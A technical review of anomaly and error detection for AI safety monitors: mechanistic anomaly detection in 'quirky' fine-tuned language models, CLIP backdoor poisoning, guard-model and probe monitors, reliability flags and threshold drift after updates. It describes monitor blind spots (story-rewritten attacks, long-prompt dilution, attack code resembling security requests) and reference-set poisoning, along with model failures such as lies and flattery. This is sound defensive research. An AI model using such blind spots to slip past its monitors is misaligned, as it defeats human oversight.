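The product was less convincing as a tuning rule. Janiak and colleagues used it to choose how strongly to shrink long vectors in each network, which lowered the average false-positive rate from 36.0% to 35.3%. For most networks, the rule selects a shrinkage strength at which the product peaks, although a low product is the good sign when comparing networks. As with steering and transfer to new classes, whether a high or low value of a geometric measure was better depended on the question.

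You cannot tell from the familiar data which directions an anomaly will disturb. Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers, using the unfamiliar pictures themselves to choose the principal components for computing Mahalanobis distance. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but components chosen for one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others. A detector tuned on one kind of anomaly may therefore perform worse on another kind than a detector that was not tuned at all.

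### Language models with a hidden quirk

Anomaly detectors could also reveal when a language model produces its answers in an unusual way, a use called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. To test this, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations, science questions and judging sentiment in text.

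The detectors learned what was normal from a trusted set of easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions were hard and used 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. A detector therefore had to respond to the switch from Alice's behavior to Bob's, and not react to the harder questions or the new names. Detection was mostly easier in an earlier version that used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because detectors could use the name itself as a cue.

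Johnston and colleagues tried detectors based on activations, estimated effects of changing attention heads (from attribution patching), and sparse autoencoder features. They scored these with Mahalanobis distance, local outlier factor (LOF) and other rules. *Online* detectors used only the trusted set, while *offline* detectors also used the unlabeled test questions.

| Detector, using activations | Llama AUROC | Mistral AUROC |
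|---|---|---|
| Best offline detector | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| LOF, online | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance, online | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The best offline detector gives extra weight to directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. This works when anomalies are common, as they were in the test set. A deployed model might behave anomalously once in a million prompts, which would add almost no variance.

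The averages don't show how much the results varied by task. On Llama, the best offline detector scored 1.00 on all five arithmetic tasks and between 0.39 and 0.79 on the other five. On three of those five, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was little to detect. Excluding those three tasks raises Llama's average from 0.79 to 0.90. But the detector also scored only 0.54 on city populations, where Llama had learned the quirk. In that task, the correct answer was "true" for every trusted question and "false" for every normal test question, a shift that could easily mask the anomaly.

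The detectors responded to the context more than to wrong answers. Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer, and on those questions the best offline detector still had an AUROC of 0.93 on Mistral and 0.81 on Llama. Such detectors are useful for noticing that a model has switched to a different way of working.

The choice between Mahalanobis distance, which fits one ellipsoid, and LOF, which uses local density, made little difference when both used activations. Their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. The two methods succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, though they may not have flagged the same prompts. The correlation fell to 0.60 when LOF used the attribution features instead. Those features did worse overall, but sometimes worked modestly where activations failed completely. Trying a different kind of feature may therefore help more than trying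 another distance rule.

Detectors again tended to do better when the classes were further apart. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the mean Alice and Bob activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The main exception was the set of science questions, which had another extreme shift in the correct answers. Like Mahalanobis cosine similarity, this ratio can't be computed without labeled examples of the new data.

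### Why unfamiliar data can look likely

A *generative model* learns a probability density from its training data and can produce new examples from it. An anomaly detector can flag inputs where this density, called the *likelihood*, is low, but it may miss unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images.

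The model trained on CIFAR-10 needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new CIFAR-10 pictures but only 2.39 bits for house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, or a density about 2^3,300 times as high. A model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures. It is puzzling that models trained on CIFAR-10 do not generate house numbers, even though they assign them a higher likelihood.

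*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) explains this with local intrinsic dimension (LID). The chance of generating an example from a region is the density there times the region's volume. Low-dimensional regions have tiny volumes, so the model generates almost nothing from them even when their density is high.

For example, suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability on a thin sheet and 0.1% on a distant thread. The sheet extends about 1 unit in two directions and the thread in one, and both are 0.0001 thick. The thread has a thousandth of the sheet's probability but only a ten-thousandth of its volume, so its density is 10 times as high. The model still generates points on the thread only once in a thousand tries. Images of house numbers correspond to the thread because they are simpler than photographs of animals.

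Kamkari and colleagues therefore flag an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its LID is low. They cannot estimate LID from an input's neighbors, because the model generates no examples near unfamiliar inputs. For models that turn random numbers into pictures through a reversible function, they count the directions in which changing the random numbers noticeably changes the picture. The table gives AUROC for this type of model.

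| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood alone | Likelihood and LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the method has two thresholds, and the AUROC assumes the best possible pair at each false-alarm rate. Finding that pair would take labeled examples of the unfamiliar data. The improvement on house numbers is still far too large for the choice of thresholds to explain.

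*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes another explanation, based on the *typical set*, the region that holds almost all of a distribution's probability. In a 3,072-dimensional normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. A rival explanation is that the fitted model contains errors. Kamkari and colleagues object that the model also assigned lower likelihoods to pictures it had generated itself than to the unfamiliar pictures. The paradox may matter less outside images, since the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) indicates that it rarely appears in tables of measurements.

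Low LID is the warning sign for unfamiliar data that is simpler than the training data, whereas adversarial images tended to have high LID. An alarm that responds only to high LID would miss this simpler data.

### Finding poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter a few training examples can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the finished model misbehave. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors in CLIP, a model that learns matching activations for images and their captions. In one attack, the researchers added a small patch to 0.01% of the training images and gave those images captions about bananas. The trained model then classified any image with the patch as a banana.

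Poisoned images have similar activations because they share the trigger, so they form a tight cluster far from everything else. In the full dataset, their nearest neighbors would be other poisoned images, so their density would look high. The researchers avoided this by searching for neighbors within random batches. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image in a batch of 1,024 has a 90% chance of being the only poisoned one, in which case all its neighbors are clean and far away.

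The table gives the average AUROC over ten attacks for two designs of image network.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| k-th-neighbor distance | 0.993 | 0.925 |
| SLOF | 0.994 | 0.924 |
| DAO | 0.994 | 0.915 |
| LID alone | 0.730 | 0.529 |

Sparse neighborhoods were enough to identify the poisoned images, and adjusting for dimension did not improve detection. LID alone was erratic, with an AUROC of 0.99 on one attack and 0.13 on another. The k-th-neighbor distance did as well as the more complicated scores, so it is the sensible first choice for this task.

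Removing the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and retraining cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The detector also found an unintended backdoor. A public dataset contained 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from a publicly released model trained on a larger, related dataset. Adding this trigger to test images made the model switch its answer to the cake caption's class 99% of the time.

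### Unfamiliar inputs to language models

The best evidence on monitoring language models comes from Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a *guard model*, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. They excluded certain kinds of failure from the training data and tested the model on seven of these, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, insecure code and lies about failed software commands.

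They added two anomaly scores to the guard's own score. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's final-layer activations from those of safe training conversations. The other was *perplexity*, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text poorly. They set each alarm threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of conversations flagged with a 9-billion-parameter guard.

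| Monitor | All seven failures | Jailbreaks | Insecure code | Harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 64.7% | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| All three | 45.7% | 70.0% | 0.6% | 97.8% |

The anomaly scores helped most with jailbreaks and hardly at all with insecure code or lies about failed commands. Mahalanobis distance helped most when a failure's activations lay away from the line between familiar safe and unsafe conversations. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few odd words in a long text barely change it. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses information from individual tokens and reports better detection of unfamiliar inputs to summarization and translation models.

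The conversations in the Swahili column were harmless and machine-translated, yet the monitor using Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of them. A 1% false-alarm rate on familiar conversations is therefore a poor guide to the rate on real traffic, which includes unfamiliar but harmless requests.

This particular error was easy to fix. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference set cut false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average detection stayed at 44.8%. Twenty examples are enough because Mahalanobis distance divides by variance. If m of N stored activations share a large shift in a new direction, that shift can add at most about N/m to the squared distance. With 20 examples among 50,000, the limit is 2,500, however large the shift. This is also a risk if an attacker can slip 20 examples into the reference set.

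Feng and colleagues did not test nearest-neighbor distance, LOF or DAO. A nearest-neighbor detector could also adapt to Swahili from 20 examples, but only if k is at most 20. With a larger k, the k-th neighbor of a new Swahili conversation would still be an English one.

Researchers have also begun to use these methods on a model's answers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of each next token as a classification and applies detectors designed for image classifiers. It reports that these detectors identify false answers in reasoning tasks with strong accuracy, using one answer per question and no additional training.

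## Building and testing a reliability flag for a safety monitor

An anomaly detector measures how unusual an input is, but the operator of a safety monitor also needs to know which of the monitor's verdicts are likely to be wrong. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) and density have not been tested directly for this purpose, but work on production probes, ordinary classifiers and cell biology gives a good idea of how to build and evaluate a flag for unreliable verdicts.

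### What production probes do with uncertain cases

Lessons from Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack probes informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes read a middle layer, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene instead of answering.

Choosing the threshold requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. The researchers gave a false alarm on an ordinary prompt a weight of 50, a missed attack a weight of 5, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question a weight of 2. False alarms on ordinary prompts weigh the most because almost all real prompts are harmless. The researchers then picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data.

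For uncertain cases, they tested a *cascade* with two thresholds. The probe classifies a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold, or harmful if its score is above the upper one. A language model judges everything in between. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, so the total cost depends almost entirely on how many prompts fall between the thresholds. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of prompts, the cascade's error rate was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

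A cascade can also run inside the probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe and add products of two, three or more coordinates only while the estimated probability of harm remains in an uncertain middle range. This cascade performed about as well as computing every term for every prompt, and used only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

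A cascade is already a kind of reliability flag. It relies on the probe's *margin*, the distance between its score and the threshold, so it cannot catch errors with a large margin. For example, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, compared with 14% in short ones. An attack that takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens contributes about 0.01% of the average, so the score probably stays well below the lower threshold and the cascade never sends the prompt to the language model.

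Kramár and colleagues largely fixed this failure by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average, which cut the misses on long prompts to 3%. But the same probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model rewrote as stories. A geometric flag would be most useful if it caught confident errors like these.

### The procedure

Suppose a company runs a probe that labels each prompt harmful or harmless. It could build a flag in seven steps:

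1. Define the target as the monitor's error, not harm. A harmful prompt that the monitor catches counts as 0, and a harmless prompt that sets off an alarm counts as 1. A flag trained to predict harm would just be a second monitor. Missed attacks and false alarms can have different causes, so it may help to fit one flag for "harmless" verdicts and another for "harmful" ones.
2. Choose a reference set. The probe's training prompts are a natural choice, because distance from them shows how far the probe is extrapolating. The company should remove near-copies, keep the labels, and store the prompts as well as their activations.
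3. Compute dimension, density and distance for each new prompt, at the layer and token position that the probe uses. Useful measurements include LID, the local outlier factor, the distance to the k-th neighbor, and the share of neighbors whose label matches the verdict. The company should also record the margin, prompt length, language and topic.
4. Fit the flag on held-out errors. The company labels a random sample of prompts that are not in the probe's training data, then trains a logistic regression to predict which verdicts are wrong. Including the training prompts would be misleading. The probe makes unusually few errors on them and they lie at distance zero from the reference set, so distance would look like a better predictor than it is. If attacks are rare, the sample will contain few missed ones, and the company will need to add known attacks.
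5. Set a review budget. If people or a language model can recheck 10% of prompts, the company flags the 10% with the highest predicted chance of error.
6. Test under shifts that were absent from fitting. The company leaves out a whole language, topic or range of prompt lengths, fits the flag on the rest, and measures how well it works on the part left out. It must also test the flag against inputs adapted to evade it, since the LID detector for images failed against attacks that its builders had not tried.
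7. Recalibrate after every model update, because both the monitor's errors and the geometry may have changed.

### A worked case

Suppose the company labels 10,000 new prompts and finds that the monitor was wrong on 400. It has the budget to review 1,000 of them. The table compares four ways of choosing which prompts to review, assuming that review corrects every error among the chosen prompts.

| Flag | Errors caught | Error rate among flagged | Error rate among the rest |
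|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40 | 4% | 4.0% |
| Geometry | 160 | 16% | 2.7% |
| Margin | 180 | 18% | 2.4% |
| Margin and geometry | 200 | 20% | 2.2% |

The monitor already supplies the margin without extra computation, and the margin catches 180 errors. The combined flag catches 20 more, which is the only benefit of computing geometry. The geometry flag by itself catches 160 errors, four times as many as random choice, but many of them are probably among the 180 that the margin catches.

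The company can also measure this gain by how many extra reviews it would take to match it without geometry. If 5% of the next prompts in order of margin are errors, reviewing another 400 prompts would catch 20 more errors. Geometry then saves about 400 reviews per 10,000 prompts, which may or may not justify the work of maintaining it. The gain also depends on the type of error, because catching 20 false alarms is much less valuable than catching 20 missed attacks.

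The more often the two flags disagree, the more likely it is that a given gain is due to chance. Suppose the combined flag catches 35 errors that the margin flag misses, and misses 15 that the margin flag catches. The standard error of the difference is about √(35 + 15), or 7, so a gain of 20 is unlikely to be chance. If the counts were 120 and 100, the standard error would be about 15, and the same gain of 20 could easily be chance.

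Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) made such a comparison in *Confidence Without Cause*. They trained a probe to predict whether irrelevant details in a physics problem would lower a model's confidence in the correct answer. Its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier that used only the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. When they repeatedly resampled the problems and scored both methods on each resample, the two performed about equally well.

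How much activations add also depends on how good the existing confidence signal is. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) predicted language models' errors on multiple-choice questions. Adding activation features to the model's own confidence raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.79 to 0.80 for Ministral-8B, which was not a significant gain. These features were not LID or density, but how much those two add probably depends on the confidence signal in the same way.

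### Risk–coverage curves

The budget of 1,000 reviews was arbitrary, and a different budget could change which flag is best. A *risk–coverage curve* shows how a flag performs at every budget. *Coverage* is the share of verdicts that the company accepts without review, and *risk* is the error rate among those verdicts.

In the worked case, the company accepts every verdict at full coverage, so the risk is 4% for every flag. At 90% coverage, the risk is 2.7% for geometry, 2.4% for the margin and 2.2% for both together. A perfect flag would send the 400 errors to review first, so its risk would reach zero at 96% coverage. A random flag's risk would stay at 4% as coverage fell.

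Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. This can mislead a company with a fixed budget, because a flag with a lower area than another can still be worse at 90% coverage.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

*Conformal calibration* sets a flag's threshold so that a chosen error rate holds, whatever the distribution of the scores. Suppose the company wants to flag at least 90% of the monitor's errors. It takes 99 errors that it did not use to fit the flag, ranks them by flag score, and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new error comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the threshold and going unflagged.

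A flag can meet the target without being useful. For example, a flag with random scores would meet it by flagging about 90% of all prompts. The guarantee also holds only on average over all errors, so the flag could catch nearly every error on English prompts but miss most errors on Thai prompts.

A related method called *Learn-then-Test* can limit the error rate among accepted verdicts instead. It approves a threshold only if a statistical test on labeled data rules out an error rate above the target. In the worked case, the combined flag leaves 200 errors among 9,000 accepted verdicts. If the company fixed the threshold in advance, the test rules out a rate above 2.6% with 95% confidence. The margin flag leaves 220 errors, too many to rule out such a rate.

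Both guarantees require new inputs to come from the same population as the calibration inputs. A new language, attack method or model version can break this condition, and these are also the situations where a monitor is most likely to fail. New errors may then tend to have lower flag scores than the calibration errors, so more than 10% of them could go unflagged.

### Trust scores for classifiers

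The trust score of Jiang and colleagues compares an input's distance to the chosen class with its distance to the nearest other class. To reduce the influence of stray examples, it can first discard the examples of each class that lie farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbor.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, given enough data and well-behaved classes, a low score means the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. This is weaker than predicting errors, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap. The score also improved less on the classifier's own confidence as they trained a digit classifier to higher accuracy, and it was no real improvement on CIFAR-100.

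Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, compute a new trust score from an input's neighbors and the classifier's output. For each class, they find the training examples nearest to the input and convert each distance d to a similarity, e^(−d). A small network, trained on separate labeled data, uses these similarities and the classifier's probabilities to predict the true class. The trust score is the probability this network gives to the class the classifier chose.

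The table shows how well three scores separated correct predictions from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

| Data and classifier | Classifier's confidence | Trust score | Neighbors and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Letters, neural network | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Credit-card default, logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), neural network | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
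| Photographs (CIFAR-10), neural network | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The combined score learns from extra labels, which gives it an advantage over plain confidence. A fairer baseline is the same small network with only the classifier's probabilities as input. Adding neighbors to the input improved on this baseline in all seven tabular datasets tested, so neighbors can contain information that a classifier's output lacks.

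The largest gain came from logistic regression on letters, probably because flat boundaries separate the groups of letters poorly, while a nearest-neighbor method can follow their shape. A linear probe is also a logistic regression, but it uses a language model's activations, which flat boundaries often separate well. The gain for a safety probe may therefore be closer to the smaller gains in the table.

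The neighbors' labels matter a great deal. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an image is, had an AUROC of 0.76 on the handwritten digits but only 0.56 on the photographs, where it was a poor predictor of whether the classifier was right.

### Nearest-neighbor distance in cell biology

Some of the strongest evidence that distance can predict errors comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*. They studied models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when a biologist suppresses one gene. They measured accuracy by the correlation across genes between the predicted and observed changes.

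Their confidence score is the cosine distance from the predicted change to the nearest measured change in the training data. A short distance means the predicted change is much like one the model was trained on. Biologists can compute the score before an experiment because it doesn't require measuring the new change.

Across three versions of the model and four cell lines, the score's rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.81, ignoring the sign. The average was 0.88 when the distance was computed from the observed response instead. The 10% of predictions with the shortest distances were about twice as accurate as the average prediction. The same threshold worked for all 12 combinations of model version and cell line.

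Two examples show why distance works here. The models accurately predicted the effect of suppressing RPL6, which codes for part of the ribosome, the structure that makes the cell's proteins. The training data included other ribosomal genes whose suppression has similar effects. The models did poorly on SNAPC5, because the effect of suppressing it resembled nothing in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues also checked for simpler explanations. Predictions of large changes tend to be more accurate, but the score still ranked predictions of similar size correctly. In a harder test, they removed a whole family of genes from training and scored the model only on that family. The correlation weakened, and its sign reversed in three of the 12 combinations, though those three results were compatible with no correlation.

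They also used Learn-then-Test, which certified a threshold for all but one combination. The guarantee failed when the new cases were farther from the training data than the calibration cases were.

These results show that a distance-based flag can work well, but the setting favors it. The models pass each gene's effect through a small set of directions learned in training, so they have trouble predicting responses unlike those in their training data. A safety probe can also fail on prompts that closely resemble its training data.

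### Confounds and confident errors

Prompt length can strongly affect estimates of dimension, as Yung and colleagues found, and long prompts also caused many of the Gemini probes to fail. A flag based on LID could therefore predict errors only because it detects long prompts, which counting tokens would do with much less compute. To control for length, the company should include it in the baseline or compare correct and wrong verdicts only among prompts of similar length.

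Topic can inflate a probe's score in the same way. When Mishra and colleagues tested a probe on 15 new groups of physics problems, it had an AUROC of 0.820. Among problems with the same type of irrelevant detail, the AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.69, so much of the apparent success came from telling the types apart. Knowing the topic can still help in practice, since reviewers may want to see more prompts on a troublesome topic, but a topic label would provide that information without any geometry.

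Confident errors in dense regions are harder to flag. A request for attack code can look much like thousands of legitimate requests from security staff. Its activation then has many close neighbors, all labeled "harmless", and the probe's score is far below the threshold, so density, neighbor labels and margin all suggest that the wrong verdict is reliable.

The company can measure how common these errors are only with a check that does not depend on the flag. It could set aside part of its budget to review randomly chosen unflagged prompts. At the worked case's 2.2% error rate, 100 random reviews a day would find about 800 errors in a year, which the company could also use to refit the flag.

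A stale reference set causes the opposite problem of flagging too many prompts, as the false alarms on harmless Swahili conversations showed. If a new language grows to 5% of the company's traffic and the flag marks all of it, those prompts take up half of a 10% review budget, even if the monitor handles them correctly. The company should review new examples before adding them to the reference set.

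### After a model update

A model update can change a monitor's scores even if nobody changes the monitor. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts triggered an alarm, and then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, which gave 18 cases.

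The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. From version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts detected dropped from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

A uniform shift in scores leaves AUROC unchanged but can cause many false alarms. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so 1% exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of harmless prompts will exceed the old threshold.

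The largest increase came from replacing a base model with its chat version, a bigger change than most chatbot operators would make. Of nine updates, mostly from one chat model to another, three changed the rate by a factor of two or more. The two groups of tests also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

Resetting the threshold is simple if the operator has kept some harmless prompts. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored prompts through the updated model and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded. In the nine cases they tested, the false-alarm rate returned to within about 2% of its target. The reset does not restore detection that the update has weakened. To find that loss, the operator needs to measure the detection rate on labeled harmful prompts, and may have to retrain the probe to fix it.

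They also tested an early warning that needs no new labels. It compares the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores before and after the update, and estimates the new false-alarm rate from a normal distribution. Across 156 combinations of model, dataset and layer, it detected 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly gave no warning in 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC detected 2% of the doubled or halved cases.

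The stored prompts need protection from tampering. When 10 of the 1,000 were high-scoring harmful prompts, the reset monitor detected less than 2% of harmful prompts. The rule allows 1% of the stored prompts to exceed the threshold, and the ten harmful prompts made up that entire 1%, so the threshold rose above every harmless score.

After a model update, a geometric flag needs more work than a probe's threshold does, because the operator has to run the whole reference set through the new model. The harm labels on stored prompts remain valid, so the operator can run those prompts through the new model and compare the monitor's verdicts with the labels to get a new list of errors for refitting the flag.

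### Numerical variation and the cost of neighbor search

The same prompt can produce slightly different activations on different runs. Servers process prompts in batches, and changing the batch size makes the hardware add numbers in a different order, which affects rounding. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on sentiment and spam probes in three language models, using several batch sizes and number formats.

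When probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between runs, compared with 2.8% at the twentieth generated token. Most of that increase came from runs in which rounding had changed the model's text. The verdict changed in 12.9% of those cases, compared with 0.15% of cases where the text appeared unchanged. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed no verdicts.

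Nearest neighbors are less stable than probe verdicts. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, two runs' lists of ten nearest neighbors had an overlap of 0.95 (1 means identical lists) at the end of the prompt. Replacing one neighbor on about a quarter of the lists would produce the same figure. By the twentieth generated token, the overlap had fallen to 0.45. Distances may change less than the lists do, because the neighbors that swap places are usually almost equally far away. The company should still run the same prompts under several server settings and count how many flags change.

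Neighbor search also requires extra computation and memory. Comparing one activation of 4,096 coordinates with 100,000 stored ones takes about 410 million multiplications, 100,000 times as many as a linear probe. A search at every token would add about 5% to the computation of a model with 8 billion parameters, so one search per prompt is practical. At two bytes per number, the stored activations take up about 0.8 gigabytes.

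Searching with fewer coordinates takes much less computation. Jiang and colleagues reduced the activations of image classifiers to 20 principal components on their larger datasets and found similar performance. For a safety monitor, the company would need to check that the discarded components do not help to identify errors.
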